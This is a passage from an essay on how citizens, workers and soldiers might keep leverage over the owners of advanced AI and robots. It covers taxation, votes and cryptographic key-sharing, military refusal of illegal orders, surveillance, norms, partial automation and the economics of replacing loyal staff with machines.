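| Refusal by soldiers and staff | Orders that have to pass through many people | The number of people who must agree | Human approval for the use of force; AI that refuses illegal orders |
| Public opinion | People who can find out what is happening and act together | Reliable information; the chance of a successful protest | Independent media; limits on surveillance |
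| Norms | Owners who care what other people think of them | Contact between owners and everyone else | Shared institutions; public honour for restraint |

**Taxation.** Carvalho describes a family that owns a car factory. The family now pays corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes, because it sells cars and spends the proceeds on food, clothes and servants. If the factory switched to making robots that grew the family's food and did the housework, there would be no sales or wages to tax. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates, but this family would owe nothing under a tax on sales. It would still owe a tax on the factory and its land, which are hard to hide.

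The political difficulty may be worse than the technical one. If wages disappeared, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support. Carvalho expects governments to strike a deal in which AI companies pay more and get a say in how the money is spent. California's government already worries about losing its richest taxpayers, and a state that got most of its revenue from three companies would have far more reason to.

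**Votes.** *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that governments now have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Those reasons would weaken if AI companies supplied most government revenue. Lobbying and false information could distort elections, which might also be too infrequent to influence very fast-moving events. Citizens would still have their votes, and a government that lost an election would still have to leave, as long as the people or machines with the weapons enforced the result.

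Some writers have looked for something other than labour that citizens could withhold in a strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* expresses hope for an arrangement that would give people comparable leverage. *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving every citizen a piece of a cryptographic key that the machines would need before they obeyed an order. If ten million citizens each held one piece and an order needed six million pieces, no single person could block an order, but just over four million people could do so by withholding their pieces.

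The essay admits it doesn't know how to make this work, and doubts that it could extend beyond one country. Nobody could read and approve thousands of orders a day, so most people would hand the job to software, and whoever controlled the software would control their votes. Asking citizens to use their keys only for rare and important orders, such as using the army at home, seems more workable.

**Refusal.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which soldiers and police restrain a government. Because they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, it can't treat them, or the part of the population they come from, too badly. They can also refuse particular orders. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that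 human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can leave room for this kind of disobedience.

Forethought recommends that military AI refuse illegal orders, that governments buy from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough military systems to stage a coup. It is hard to specify when an AI should refuse, because in a constitutional crisis two authorities may each claim that the law is on their side. Thousands of soldiers in that position would each use their own judgement, but if the machines all followed one set of rules, whoever wrote the rules would have decided for all of them.

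Public opinion restrains a government only if people can act on it. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduced unrest. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that Acemoglu and co-authors have modelled a choice between sharing wealth, regulating automation and repressing the public. In their model, more automation makes repression more worthwhile, and vice versa. This is plausible, because automation leaves more people with a grievance, and a government that can put down protests has less need to slow automation. If so, limits on surveillance would also protect people's chance of getting a share of the gains from automation.

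**Norms.** A feudal lord was far richer than his peasants, but he dealt with a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith and owed them traditional duties. Carvalho thinks that owners with robots could live apart from everyone else and lose any sympathy for them. Norms are probably the weakest restraint on an owner who doesn't need to be liked. They matter more for judges, officers and engineers, who would have little reason to use the other pressures against him without norms of duty.

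### Partial automation

Most of these arguments assume that AI can do everything. Before that, AI may go through a long period when it can do most things but not all, and some of the pressures would work quite differently during that time.

If a company with 5,000 workers produces $100 million of output a day, a strike by all of them costs the owner $20,000 a day per striker. Suppose AI then takes over most of the jobs, leaving 500 workers whom the company cannot do without. A strike by those 500 still stops all output, so each striker now costs the owner $200,000 a day. Their bargaining power has risen tenfold, while the other 4,500 have none. The owner can also buy off the workers he still needs more easily, because a bonus of $1 million each now costs him $500 million instead of $5 billion. He may be able to pay less if any of the other 4,500 can do the remaining jobs.

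Under partial automation, strikes can therefore remain powerful without benefiting the public. The last engineers and electricians whose work is still needed might bargain on behalf of the rest of the population, or they might accept higher pay for themselves. The law could help by protecting strikes over matters other than the strikers' own pay.

Wages are a poor guide to how much leverage people have kept. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in twelve industrialised countries, labour's share of output is above the level that would maximise wages. If the estimate is right, a technology that reduced that share could raise workers' pay while leaving them with less leverage over the owners, unless they also owned much of the machinery.

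Borretti concedes that people might keep productive roles alongside AI because of comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by specialising in what they do least badly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Dario Amodei, who expects comparative advantage to keep people relevant in the short term but not in the long run. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour in 2025 and could cost less than $1 an hour after large-scale production. A person competing directly with such a robot might find work but earn too little to buy food.

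*The benevolence of the butcher* considers deliberately keeping automation partial, by developing AI for mental work but not robots, so that owners would still need people to grow food and mine minerals. Its author doubts that a society unable to stop itself from building the AI would hold back from building robots, and finds it ironic that keeping people powerful would mean sending them back to the fields and mines.

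Soldiers could lose their leverage much sooner than workers. Strikes remain a threat until machines can do every essential job, but a coup may need only a small force. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. An army that is one-tenth automated might therefore be dangerous if one person commands the automated part. Rules about who commands military AI are more urgent than the overall pace of automation suggests.

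### Owners who undervalue loyalty

An owner who thinks everyone works only for money should be easier to restrain while he still needs people. His staff have little reason to stand by him when a court or regulator acts against him, and a rival can hire them away. He could not count on the kind of support Altman got from OpenAI's employees. If he had also neglected public opinion, voters would be more willing to tax him, although cheap AI persuasion might help him win back some support.

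The same owner would probably replace people sooner. Suppose a guard costs $100,000 a year, and robots that do the job equally well are getting cheaper. An owner who values the guard's loyalty at $30,000 a year will switch when a robot costs less than $70,000 a year. An owner who sees no value in loyalty will switch at $100,000, which is about 15 months earlier if the price of robots falls by a quarter each year. If he also fears betrayal and counts that risk as a cost of $30,000 a year, he will switch at $130,000, more than two years before the owner who values loyalty.

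The owner who values loyalty also buys the robots eventually, and a delay of fifteen months is short. His attitude affects the timing much more than the result. For a government, the important difference is whether an owner still needs people. If it adopts a limit before he switches to robots, his staff and guards might refuse to help him break it.

Replacing people with machines would not necessarily protect an owner who mistakes paid obedience for loyalty, because he may take a machine's obedience for granted too. The men in Rushkoff's story hoped that robots would free them from having to trust their guards. But unless an owner understands the machine himself, he will depend on the engineers who maintain it and the company that updates it, and he will have given them little reason to care what happens to him.
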